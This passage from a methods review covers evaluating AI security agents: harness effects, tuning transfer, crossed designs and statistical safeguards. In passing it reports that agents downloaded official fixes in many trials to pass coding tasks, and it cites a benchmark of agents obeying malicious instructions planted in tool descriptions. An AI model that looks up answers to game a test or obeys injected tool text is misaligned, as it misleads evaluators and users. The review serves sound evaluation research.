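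According to Lee and Brumley, the Incalmo study found that existing open-source systems using models such as Sonnet 4 could not complete these multi-host attacks. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a reference harness for penetration testing, cites earlier reports that translation layers improve smaller models' results on such tasks. Those findings concern older models, and several newer ones have since completed the 32-step attack in The Last Ones with a simple harness.

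A success with a translation layer is evidence that the model can plan an attack across a network. It is much weaker evidence that the model can exploit a vulnerability, because the layer's library may have handled the exploit. Running the same model with the layer and with a plain shell would help show where the difficulty lies. If the model succeeds only with the layer, it probably planned adequately but could not turn the plan into working commands.

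### Comparing a harness swap with a plain rerun

Language models give different answers from one run to the next, so two harnesses can differ in score by chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly to measure how large these chance differences are. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single shell tool. The tasks came mainly from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software projects. No security study in this section compares its results with plain reruns as thoroughly.

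On the 45 hardest tasks, an identical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. None of the three harnesses was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, although Claude Code sends about twenty times as much introductory text with every step.

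For some models, scores did differ between harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A likely reason is that OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Costs varied more than scores, and for one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

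Other researchers report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests on a small version of the same benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in one harness and 34% in another. The gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered study of general assistant tasks that found differences of up to 28 points for the same model.

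Differences of 34 points are too large to be rerun noise. They are compatible with Liu and Han's results because the harnesses Liu and Han compared were more equally suited to their task. All three were mature coding tools that let the model read files, edit them and run commands, while the 34-point gaps are between a harness made for software tasks and a general-purpose one. A poor adapter between the harness and the benchmark can have an even bigger effect. Liu and Han cite one harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Once a harness has the functions a task requires, further improvements seem to raise the score much less. *Beyond the Model* (2026) similarly found that the benefit of a harness depends on the kind of task, and comes more from controlling how the agent explores and acts than from adding components.

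Small samples explain some of the remaining disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness in a customer-service benchmark moved one model's score by up to 0.267, but each score came from a single attempt at 15 tasks, so that change amounts to four tasks. They describe the chance variation as about equally large. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and that one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. *Cybench* has 40 tasks, so a gap of a dozen points between two harnesses could easily be due to chance. Rerunning each harness is the easiest safeguard.

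It also helps to separate runs that ended properly from runs that did not. *When Agents Fail* (2026) calls the share of attempts that finish normally and hand over a valid result the valid completion rate, whether or not the result is right. If an invalid attempt always counts as a failure, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{valid}).$$

In the PocketAgents trials, the defenders stopped the attack in 13 of 18 runs, and four of the five failures lacked the required report. The other 14 runs were valid, a valid completion rate of 78%, and the defenders succeeded in 13 of them (93%). Changing the harness to fix the reports might raise the score considerably without making the agent better at recognising attacks.

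### Tuning in one setting and testing in another

Tuning often happens before an evaluation, out of the evaluator's sight. An evaluator can learn more by tuning an agent deliberately. Let $h_0$ be the untuned harness and $h_A$ the same harness after tuning on benchmark $A$. The effect of that tuning on benchmark $B$ is

$$G_{A \to B} = R_B(h_A) - R_B(h_0),$$

where $R_B$ is the score on $B$. The untuned score on $B$ is essential. Without it, a drop from $A$ to $B$ might only mean that $B$ is harder. If $G_{A \to B}$ is positive, some of the tuning carried over, and if it is negative, the tuning did harm in the new setting.

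Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Harmony Harness* with two benchmarks for writing secure code, SecRepoBench and BaxBench. To pass a task, an agent has to write code that works and withstands a known attack. A language model tuned the harness by reading the results of failed attempts and rewriting prompts, tools and control logic. The comparison method, Meta-harness, rewrites the harness as one block, while Harmony Harness keeps general parts separate from parts made for one benchmark. For example, shortening long tool output is general, but deciding which lines of a particular compiler's log to cut is specific.

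The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. The tuned harnesses had been tuned only on the other benchmark.

| Harness | SecRepoBench | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 46.7 | 42.9 |
| Meta-harness | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 70.0 | 57.1 |

For Meta-harness, $G_{A \to B}$ is −10.0 points on SecRepoBench and −3.6 on BaxBench, so discarding the tuning when moving to a new benchmark would have given better results. For Harmony Harness, $G_{A \to B}$ is +23.3 points on SecRepoBench and +14.2 on BaxBench. Tuning Harmony Harness on SecRepoBench itself raised its score by 30.0 points to 76.7%, so tuning on the other benchmark provided more than three quarters of that gain.

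Each test has only 28 to 30 tasks, so Meta-harness's losses of three tasks and one task are weak evidence that its tuning did harm, though they are good reason to doubt that it helped. Harmony Harness's gains of seven tasks and four are easier to believe because, after tuning on BaxBench, it also raised the pass rate on CWEval by 14.3 points. CWEval has 357 tasks in a different format and includes two programming languages that BaxBench lacks.

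Yu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the separation of general from benchmark-specific parts, because only the general parts run on a new benchmark. Harmony Harness also has a component that assembles a new workflow for every task, which Meta-harness lacks. On SecRepoBench itself, adding the separation to an earlier version of the method raised the pass rate by 3.4 points, and adding the workflow component raised it by another 10.0. One could test which of the two produces the transfer by also loading the benchmark-specific parts on the new benchmark and seeing whether the score falls.

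Gains from tuning can fail to carry over to new tasks even within one benchmark. Yu and colleagues held out some SecRepoBench tasks with types of crash that were not in the tuning tasks. A method called DGM improved security by 20.0 points on the tuning tasks but did not improve it on the held-out tasks. Harmony Harness improved security by 36.6 points on the tuning tasks and 20.0 points on the held-out tasks.

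### A tuned harness on new software projects

*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre et al., 2026) tuned harnesses for agents that repair vulnerabilities. An agent receives a program's source code and an input that makes the program misbehave, and must write a patch. In each round of tuning, the agent attempts 24 training vulnerabilities twice each. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the records of these attempts and writes two plans for changing the harness. Both changed versions of the harness then run on a fixed set of 40 other tasks, called the gate. The software keeps a plan only if it improves the results on the gate and does so again in fresh runs.

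The training set has 153 vulnerabilities from 59 software projects, none of which appears in the three test benchmarks. A filter also removes any edit that mentions files or functions from the developers' patches. However, five of the seven projects in the gate also appear in SEC-bench, one of the test benchmarks, so the separation is incomplete. The optimising model was never given the records of the gate runs, but their results determined which of its edits were kept. CyberGym-E2E and PatchBench share no projects with the training set or the gate, so they are the cleaner test.

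The table gives the percentage of vulnerabilities repaired. The rows for trained weights use the untuned harness.

| Model | Version | SEC-bench | CyberGym-E2E | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Untuned | 45.5 | 40.2 | 5.3 |
| | Tuned harness | 77.7 | 70.7 | 18.5 |
| | Trained weights | 57.5 | 53.7 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Untuned | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| | Tuned harness | 40.8 | 17.1 | 10.4 |
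| | Trained weights | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Untuned | 59.5 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| | Tuned harness | 91.8 | 73.9 | 28.3 |

Every tuned harness outperformed the untuned one on all three benchmarks, and Lbath and colleagues report that all nine gains are statistically significant. This is strong evidence that harness tuning can transfer to unfamiliar projects. The kind of task stayed the same throughout, so the results do not extend to finding vulnerabilities or investigating an intrusion.

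The transfer is plausible because the harnesses mostly build in good working habits. Gemma-4-31B used to get stuck repeating one command dozens of times. Its new harness interrupts repetition, lets the agent start over with a note to itself, and requires it to state a hypothesis before each command. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B used to stop too soon, so its harness provides a tool that rebuilds the program and tests the patch, and prevents the agent from finishing until the test succeeds.

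The valid completion rate helps explain Gemma-4-31B's large gain. In the untuned harness, 45% of its SEC-bench runs hit a limit before it submitted a patch, compared with 0.5% in the tuned harness. If all unfinished runs failed, its success rate among finished runs was $45.5/55 \approx 83\%$ before tuning and $77.7/99.5 \approx 78\%$ after. These rates suggest that much of the gain came from getting the model to finish. The drop does not mean that its patches got worse, because the runs it finished before tuning were probably the easier ones. In METR's terms, the tuning removed a spurious bottleneck, and the untuned score had understated what the model could do.

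### Tuning to a model

A harness can also fit one model too closely. Lbath and colleagues moved their harnesses between models and measured the change in success rate on SEC-bench. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. It raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5 points, but the harness built for Gemma-4-31B raised it by 32.2. Harnesses built for the two Gemma models made little or no difference to Nemotron-3.5.

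*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes a commonly recommended protocol, the locked harness, in which every model runs in the same harness. This prevents a developer from winning through a better harness, but the locked harness may suit some models better than others, as coaching suited GPT-5.5 and not Gemini. A fairer comparison reports two scores for each model, one in a common harness and one in a harness tuned for that model, with the same tuning budget for every model. If a model leads on both scores, the harness is unlikely to be the reason.

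### Training the weights on the same tasks

Developers can also train the model itself on security tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Lbath and colleagues used this method to train the two Gemma models on the same vulnerabilities used for harness tuning, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

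Weight training also transferred to new projects for Gemma-4-31B. Training on 384 attempts raised its success rate by 12.0 points on SEC-bench, 13.5 on CyberGym-E2E and 11.7 on PatchBench. The tuned harness had needed only 190 attempts. With 1,408 attempts, the trained weights matched the tuned harness on SEC-bench, so the advantage of harness tuning for this model was that it needed fewer attempts.

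Gemma-4-E4B did not improve significantly with weight training, even after 3,584 attempts. It solved fewer than 5% of the SEC-bench tasks before training, so nearly every training attempt earned a reward of zero and provided little signal to learn from. The optimising model could still learn from failed attempts by reading them. An evaluator who had tried only weight training might have concluded that Gemma-4-E4B could not learn to repair vulnerabilities.

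The comparison is uneven because the harness method had help from a much stronger model, which also read the developers' patches. Shorter tuning runs without those patches brought Gemma-4-E4B to 20.2% on SEC-bench. Gemma-4-31B gained only 6.5 points when it improved its own harness. The optimiser's knowledge and skill are therefore part of the tuning effort.

A trained model's performance can also depend on the harness used in training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another, while untrained models varied far less. A test that changes the network but keeps the harness would miss this. An evaluator with both the original and the trained weights can run each in the training harness and in a new one. If the trained model's advantage disappears in the new harness, the training mainly taught it to use the old one.

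### What an evaluator should disclose

A score is hard to interpret without a record of the tuning behind it, so every result should come with answers to three questions. The table lists the answers for one of the repair agents.

| Question | Lbath and colleagues' agent with Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|
| What did the agent, its developers or an optimising program see beforehand? | Training vulnerabilities from a pool of 153 in 59 projects, with developers' patches; pass rates on 40 gate tasks, some from projects that also appear in SEC-bench |
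| What did they adjust? | Instructions, an editing tool, a guard against repetition and an option to restart; not the weights |
| How many tries did they allow? | Up to 12 rounds of tuning with two plans each; one attempt per task in the final test, averaged over at least two passes |

The answers should cover small efforts too, because developers could easily regard them as routine preparation and leave them out. The calls to the optimising model for this harness took 85 minutes and cost about $22. The adaptation of offensive agents that Wei and colleagues tested in 2025 took eight hours on one graphics processor.

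The more versions a developer tries, the more keeping the best one inflates the score, even when no version is better than the others. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good harnesses on 40 tasks, and each has a 50% chance of solving any task. The best of the ten will solve about 62% on average, through luck alone. Running the winner again on the same tasks would remove most of this inflation, and Lbath and colleagues' gate includes such a rerun. The winner may still suit those particular tasks, which only a test on new ones can reveal. Another safeguard is to name the main comparison in advance. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested six kinds of background information and had chosen the call graph in the table above as their main one beforehand. A different call graph gave GPT-5.5 its best result, 91.0 vulnerabilities per run, and choosing it as the main one afterwards would have made the information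 look more useful.

Attempts during the test need the same treatment. Lee and Brumley combine three attempts per bug, which suits measuring what a model can achieve at its best. Someone deploying an agent that gets one chance at each incident needs the average result for a single attempt.

Outside evaluators often cannot answer the first question for a commercial model, and should then record its prior exposure as unknown. They can still describe their own harness and tuning in full and compare harnesses for that model, but they should not claim that its score shows how it performs without adjustment to the environment.

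## Combining the changes in one design and computing the result

Deploying a security agent at a second company often changes the network, the log format and the harness together, and the resulting drop in performance may differ from the sum of the drops caused by each change alone. For example, an agent might handle either an unfamiliar log format or unfamiliar hostnames by relying on the one it knows, but fail when both are new. An evaluator can detect this only by testing the changes both separately and in combination.

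Statisticians call an experiment that tests every combination a factorial design. R. A. Fisher developed such designs in the early 20th century, mainly for agricultural research. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) reviews his reasons. One was that the effect of one treatment may depend on another, and measuring this interaction requires testing the first treatment both with and without the second.

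### The crossed design step by step

1. State the claim and where it should hold. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) distinguishes fixed factors from random factors, which are the ones the claim generalises over. A claim might be that a defender keeps most of its success rate in Linux networks of 10 to 50 hosts. The network is then a random factor, and the evaluator should draw several networks from that range.
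2. Fix the attack intent and the policy. The attacker takes the same actions in every cell (combination of settings), and the same rules limit what the agent may do.
3. Build the cells. Two environments and two log formats make four. For a test on recorded logs, run the attack once in each network, record every event and write each recording in both formats. Then run an oracle on all four cells to check that the evidence is there. Barbieri and colleagues warn against changing several things unnoticed at this stage. A new network should change the table of correct hosts and processes, for example, but not the attack.
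4. Freeze the agent. Use the same model version, prompts, tools and stored knowledge throughout, and clear the agent's memory before each run. Record the harness version too, because popular coding harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite.
5. Repeat the runs, mixing the order of the cells. If the model's provider changes something halfway through, the change will then affect all four.
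6. Score detection, grounding, cost and policy compliance separately, as *ARENA* does, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. *ARENA*'s design also includes a run with the same background activity and no attack, which penalises an agent that detects more simply by flagging more.
7. Attribute the losses. Calculate what each change costs, then use failure labels such as *ARENA*'s to see how the runs failed.

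### What published tests leave out

As of December 2026, no published security benchmark appears to have run all four cells with the same attack. Barbieri and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations do not hold the attack intent fixed while varying the environment and the observations, but their own experiment varies only the log format. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang and colleagues vary the available logs in seven ways but keep each intrusion in one simulated network.

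Tests of offensive agents have mostly varied the network. In the NetSecGame study, Lukáš and colleagues changed only the network's addresses. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) introduced a simulator that generates a network with a new layout, size and set of host properties for every attempt. Agents trained on one fixed network did poorly on new ones, while agents trained on varied networks performed consistently. Because several properties changed together, the result does not show which one the agents trained on a fixed network had relied on.

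*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) tested general tool-using agents on a full crossing of task settings, with 192 combinations. One setting was whether the agent saw a snapshot of the current state or only a history of events. For one controller, the effect of this choice differed by 98 percentage points between tasks with the smallest and largest "active width", another setting. An evaluator who compared snapshots with histories at only one width could have badly misjudged this controller. For a different controller, every interaction between two settings was zero.

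### A worked example

In this invented example, a defensive agent investigates the same intrusion in two networks, each with two log formats. The table gives its success rates.

| | Home log format | New log format |
|---|---|---|
| Home network | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| New network | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The new format alone costs the agent 0.30, and the new network alone costs it 0.10. If the losses simply added up, the agent would score 0.50 with both changes. It scores 0.30, a joint loss of 0.60, so 0.20 of the loss comes from the combination. As a formula, the interaction is

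$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{format}} - Y_{\text{network}} + Y_{\text{home}} = 0.30 - 0.60 - 0.80 + 0.90 = -0.20,$$

where each $Y$ is the score in one cell. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same sign convention in a study of prompts with three factors. A negative value means that the combination does more damage than the sum of its parts.

Because the changes interact, no single number gives the log format's share of the joint loss. The new format lowers the agent's score by 0.30 in the home network and by 0.50 in the new one, so the evaluator should publish all four scores. Based on these scores, converting the second company's logs into the home format without losing evidence should raise the agent's score there from 0.30 to 0.80.

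The size of an interaction depends on the scale. The agent keeps two thirds of its score in the new format and eight ninths in the new network, so if losses multiply instead of adding up, the predicted score with both changes is $0.90 \times 2/3 \times 8/9 \approx 0.53$. Statisticians often use log-odds for success rates because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and on that scale the prediction is 0.40. The observed 0.30 is below all three predictions, so the combined loss is larger than the separate losses predict on any of these scales.

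Scores near 0 or 1 need more care. If the separate losses had been 0.50 and 0.60, the additive prediction would have been −0.20. No agent can score below zero, so the formula would have given a positive interaction whatever the agent did.

### When the new setting is simply harder

The new network in the example might be harder for any agent, perhaps because it has more background traffic. Evaluators cannot distinguish this added difficulty from tuning to the home network using only one agent's scores.

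Biologists face the same problem when they test whether a population has adapted to its home site, because the site may just be a better place to live. According to *Trophic generalism in the winter moth*, comparing a population's success at home and away is likely to mislead when sites differ in quality. The usual solution is a reciprocal transplant, in which researchers put each of two populations in both sites. *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, by Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues, gives recommendations for analysing such experiments.

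An evaluator can do the same with two agents. Start with two copies of one agent, tune copy A on the first setting and copy B on the second, and test both copies in both settings. These scores are also invented:

| Agent | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| A, tuned on the first | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B, tuned on the second | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Suppose each score is the sum of an overall average $\mu$, the agent's general strength $q_a$, the easiness of the setting $d_s$, and a home advantage $h$ that applies only where developers tuned the agent:

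$$Y_{as} = \mu + q_a + d_s + h \cdot [\text{agent } a \text{ is at home in setting } s].$$

The bracket is 1 at home and 0 away. Averaging the two agents' drops from home to away then gives

$$h = \frac{(Y_{A1} - Y_{A2}) + (Y_{B2} - Y_{B1})}{2} = \frac{0.35 + 0.25}{2} = 0.30.$$

Each agent's general strength cancels within its own drop. The easiness terms cancel when the two drops are added, because A moves from the first setting to the second and B moves the other way. The agents average 0.75 in the first setting and 0.70 in the second, so the second is 0.05 harder. A's drop of 0.35 therefore consists of 0.30 in lost home advantage and 0.05 in added difficulty.

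### What the crossover assumes

The calculation assumes that the harder setting lowers both agents' scores by the same amount. If it instead lowers them by the same proportion, the evaluator can divide each score by the average for its setting, as *Local Adaptation Is Highest in Populations With Stable Long‐Term Growth* does for populations at different sites. A then scores 1.20 at home and 0.79 away, and B scores 1.21 at home and 0.80 away, so the conclusion is the same in this example.

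Neither agent should have had exposure to the other's setting, since that would shrink the measured home advantage. If the two agents have different home advantages, the formula gives their average.

The developers should also tune both agents with the same method and the same effort. The harness swaps by Lbath and colleagues show why, although they were between models rather than settings. GPT-OSS-120B scored 44.4 points higher in its own harness, which Claude Opus 5.5 had tuned, than in one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B, which Muse-Glimmer had tuned itself. When Muse-Glimmer tuned both harnesses, the gap was only 16.0 points. The same correction reduced the gap for Gemma-4-31B from 7.7 points to 2.2. Much of the apparent fit between harness and model evidently came from a better optimiser.

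### Adding an untuned agent and an oracle

The home advantage does not show whether tuning helps or harms an agent away from home. To find out, the evaluator has to run the untuned version in both settings. Two different sets of untuned scores are compatible with the crossover above:

| Untuned score, first / second setting | Effect of tuning at home | Effect of tuning away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.50 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
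| 0.70 / 0.65 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

The home advantage is 0.30 in both rows, but a company moving the agent to the other setting should keep the tuning in the first case and remove it in the second.

The untuned version can also stand in for a second tuned agent when nobody can build one. A drops by 0.35 between the settings and the untuned version drops by 0.05, so the difference is again 0.30. This assumes that the untuned version is equally unfamiliar with both settings, which is hard to confirm for a commercial model.

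*CoTrace* (2026) compared trained models with their untrained base model on command-line tasks. Two trained versions had gained 10 and 12 tasks on the Tmax benchmark. On a different benchmark and harness, the base model solved 18.7 of 89 tasks on average, the version with supervised training solved 18.3, and the version with reinforcement learning solved about one more than the base model. The paper attributes a substantial part of the original gains to the pairing of model and harness. But this test changed both the tasks and the harness, so it cannot show which change removed the gains. On a third benchmark, *CoTrace* tested the models in both harnesses, and the version with reinforcement learning beat the base model in each.

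An untuned agent shows how hard a setting is for an ordinary agent, while an oracle shows how much of the setting any agent could solve from the evidence. Suppose that in the four-cell example the oracle solved every task in three cells but only 80% of tasks in the cell with both changes. Missing evidence could then account for the whole interaction of 0.20. The evaluator should recalculate all four scores using only the tasks that the oracle can solve in every cell, much as *APTInvestBench* compares only actions provable in both conditions.

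### Reruns and seeds

Scores also differ between identical runs. Liu and Han cite a study that ran one unchanged coding agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that its scores differed by up to 6 points. Some variation remained even when the model's sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, was set to zero. An evaluator can rerun the home cell to measure how much its score varies by chance.

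An evaluation can give identical results on every rerun and still depend on arbitrary details. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran seven agents on Agent Security Bench, which measures how often agents obey malicious instructions planted in tool descriptions. With the same random seed, every rerun gave identical outcomes. A new seed changed up to 17% of an agent's outcomes, but the agent's overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because many changes cancelled out. The seed affected only the order in which the software listed the agent's tools. Fixing the order did not solve the problem, because the attack success rate was up to 19 points higher with one sort order than with the other. Evaluators should therefore vary details like tool order between runs and average the results.

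Bounite and Iklassov also propose a strict test for a difference between two conditions. They measure the share of outcomes that changes with the seed in each condition and add the two shares. They accept the difference only if it is larger than this sum with both the original seeds and new ones. If a new seed changed 7% of outcomes in every cell of the four-cell example, the threshold would be 0.14. The loss of 0.30 from the new log format would exceed it, but the loss of 0.10 from the new network would not.

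This test guards against the worst case, in which all the changes push the score in one direction, so it can miss real effects. Averaging is more sensitive. When the researchers added a 3-point effect to one agent's data, an analysis that averaged six tool orders for each condition detected it in all 2,000 trials, while a standard test on single runs detected it in 29.5%.

### How many runs and how many networks

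For two cells with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ independent runs each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With 200 runs per cell and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two cells is 0.05, so a 95% interval extends about 0.10 either way. An interaction combines four cells, which raises the standard error to 0.07. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 400 runs per cell.

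At the success rates in the four-cell example, the estimated interaction would be −0.20 ± 0.12 with 200 runs per cell. With 50 runs per cell, the margin would be ± 0.23, wide enough to include zero.

Runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. Suppose each cell's 200 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of ten intrusions. Some intrusions may succeed almost every time and others almost never. In the extreme case, the intrusion alone decides the outcome, and each cell has only ten independent results. If the two cells also use different intrusions, the standard error then rises from 0.05 to 0.22.

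If every cell uses the same intrusions, the evaluator can first calculate the losses within each intrusion. The evaluator can then get an interval by resampling whole intrusions, keeping all the runs of each one together. Wang and colleagues go further in *APTInvestBench* and group all the reconstructions based on the same real incident.

Adding runs cannot make up for testing on too few networks. Suppose the loss from moving to a new network has a standard deviation of 0.15 across the networks the claim covers. With five new networks, the standard error of the average loss is at least $0.15/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.07$, however many runs each network gets. With 20 networks, the minimum is about 0.03. An evaluator who can do 1,000 runs and wants to generalise across networks will usually learn more from 50 runs in each of 20 networks than from 500 in each of two.

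### Splitting the variance between model and harness

The same approach extends to designs with many models and harnesses. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. For each type of task, they write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$ as

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

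Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the pair's average minus $(\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h)$, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the run's deviation from its pair's average. If every pair has the same number of runs, squaring each part and summing over all runs gives

$$SS_{\text{total}} = SS_{\text{model}} + SS_{\text{harness}} + SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{rerun}}.$$

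Dividing each term by the total gives its share of the variance. Here is an invented example with two models, two harnesses and two runs of each pair:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.72, 0.68 | 0.62, 0.58 |
| Model 2 | 0.42, 0.38 | 0.52, 0.48 |

The overall average is 0.55. The models average 0.65 and 0.45, so each $\alpha$ is 0.10 in size and $SS_{\text{model}} = 8 \times 0.10^2 = 0.08$. Both harnesses average 0.55, so $SS_{\text{harness}} = 0$. The interactions are all 0.05 in size and the rerun deviations are all 0.02, so their sums of squares are 0.02 and 0.0032. The shares are 77.5% for the model, 0% for the harness, 19.4% for the interaction and 3.1% for reruns. A reader who saw only the harness averages would think that the choice of harness does not matter, although each model scores 0.10 higher in one harness than in the other.

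In the medical study, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. Wang, Zhao and Ding needed repeated runs to separate the interaction from chance. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same kind of interaction for ten models in seven harnesses, but with only one run of each combination per task, so its figures include chance differences between runs.

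They did check whether the best pairings carried over to new tasks. When they used one set of tasks to choose a harness for each model, the share of other tasks completed in full was about 2.5 to 2.7 points higher than with one harness for all models. The average score, which includes partial credit, changed by no more than 0.14 points, so little of the apparent fit between models and harnesses in the average scores carried over to new tasks.

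Shares of variance are hard to compare between studies. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which crossed models, harnesses and safety benchmarks, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance and its interaction with the benchmark 1.5%. These shares probably differ from the medical study's partly because they come from 60,112 separate observations, which include differences between questions that averaging over tasks removes. Individual effects can also be large even when the share is small. One harness lowered scores on one benchmark by about 19 points and raised them on another by about 8, and in the most extreme case the harness changed a model's score by 47.5 points. Evaluators should therefore publish the score for every cell alongside the shares.

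### Common errors and how they show in the data

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The new format or network lacks necessary evidence | The oracle's score falls too, and the agent's losses fall mostly on tasks the oracle cannot solve |
| The new setting is harder for everyone | The untuned agent loses about as much as the tuned one |
| Two components changed together | There are scores for the home cell and the fully changed cell, but none in between |
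| The agent kept learning during the test | Scores rise with the order of the runs, and its memory files differ between the first run and the last |
| The agent could look up the answer | Traces show downloads of the solution; Liu and Han discarded early runs because 71% of trials with two model families had fetched the official fix |
| The scoring program counted crashed runs as results | Scores are extreme and the traces empty; in one test by Bounite and Iklassov, the server rejected every request and the benchmark reported that no attack had succeeded |
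| The agent looks safer because it does less | Both attacks and useful actions decline |
| The run budget suits only one format | Many runs in the other format end at the limit, and the score rises with a larger budget |
| A seed or list order drives the result | Runs with the same seed agree, but runs with different seeds do not |
| The analysis treats repeats of one scenario as independent | The interval becomes much wider after resampling whole scenarios |
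| Gains and losses cancel | Average scores barely change, but more tasks switch between success and failure than in a plain rerun |
| Scores are close to 0 or 1 | The interaction shrinks or changes sign on the log-odds scale |
| One agent in a crossover had better tuning | The home advantage changes when both agents get the same optimiser and effort |
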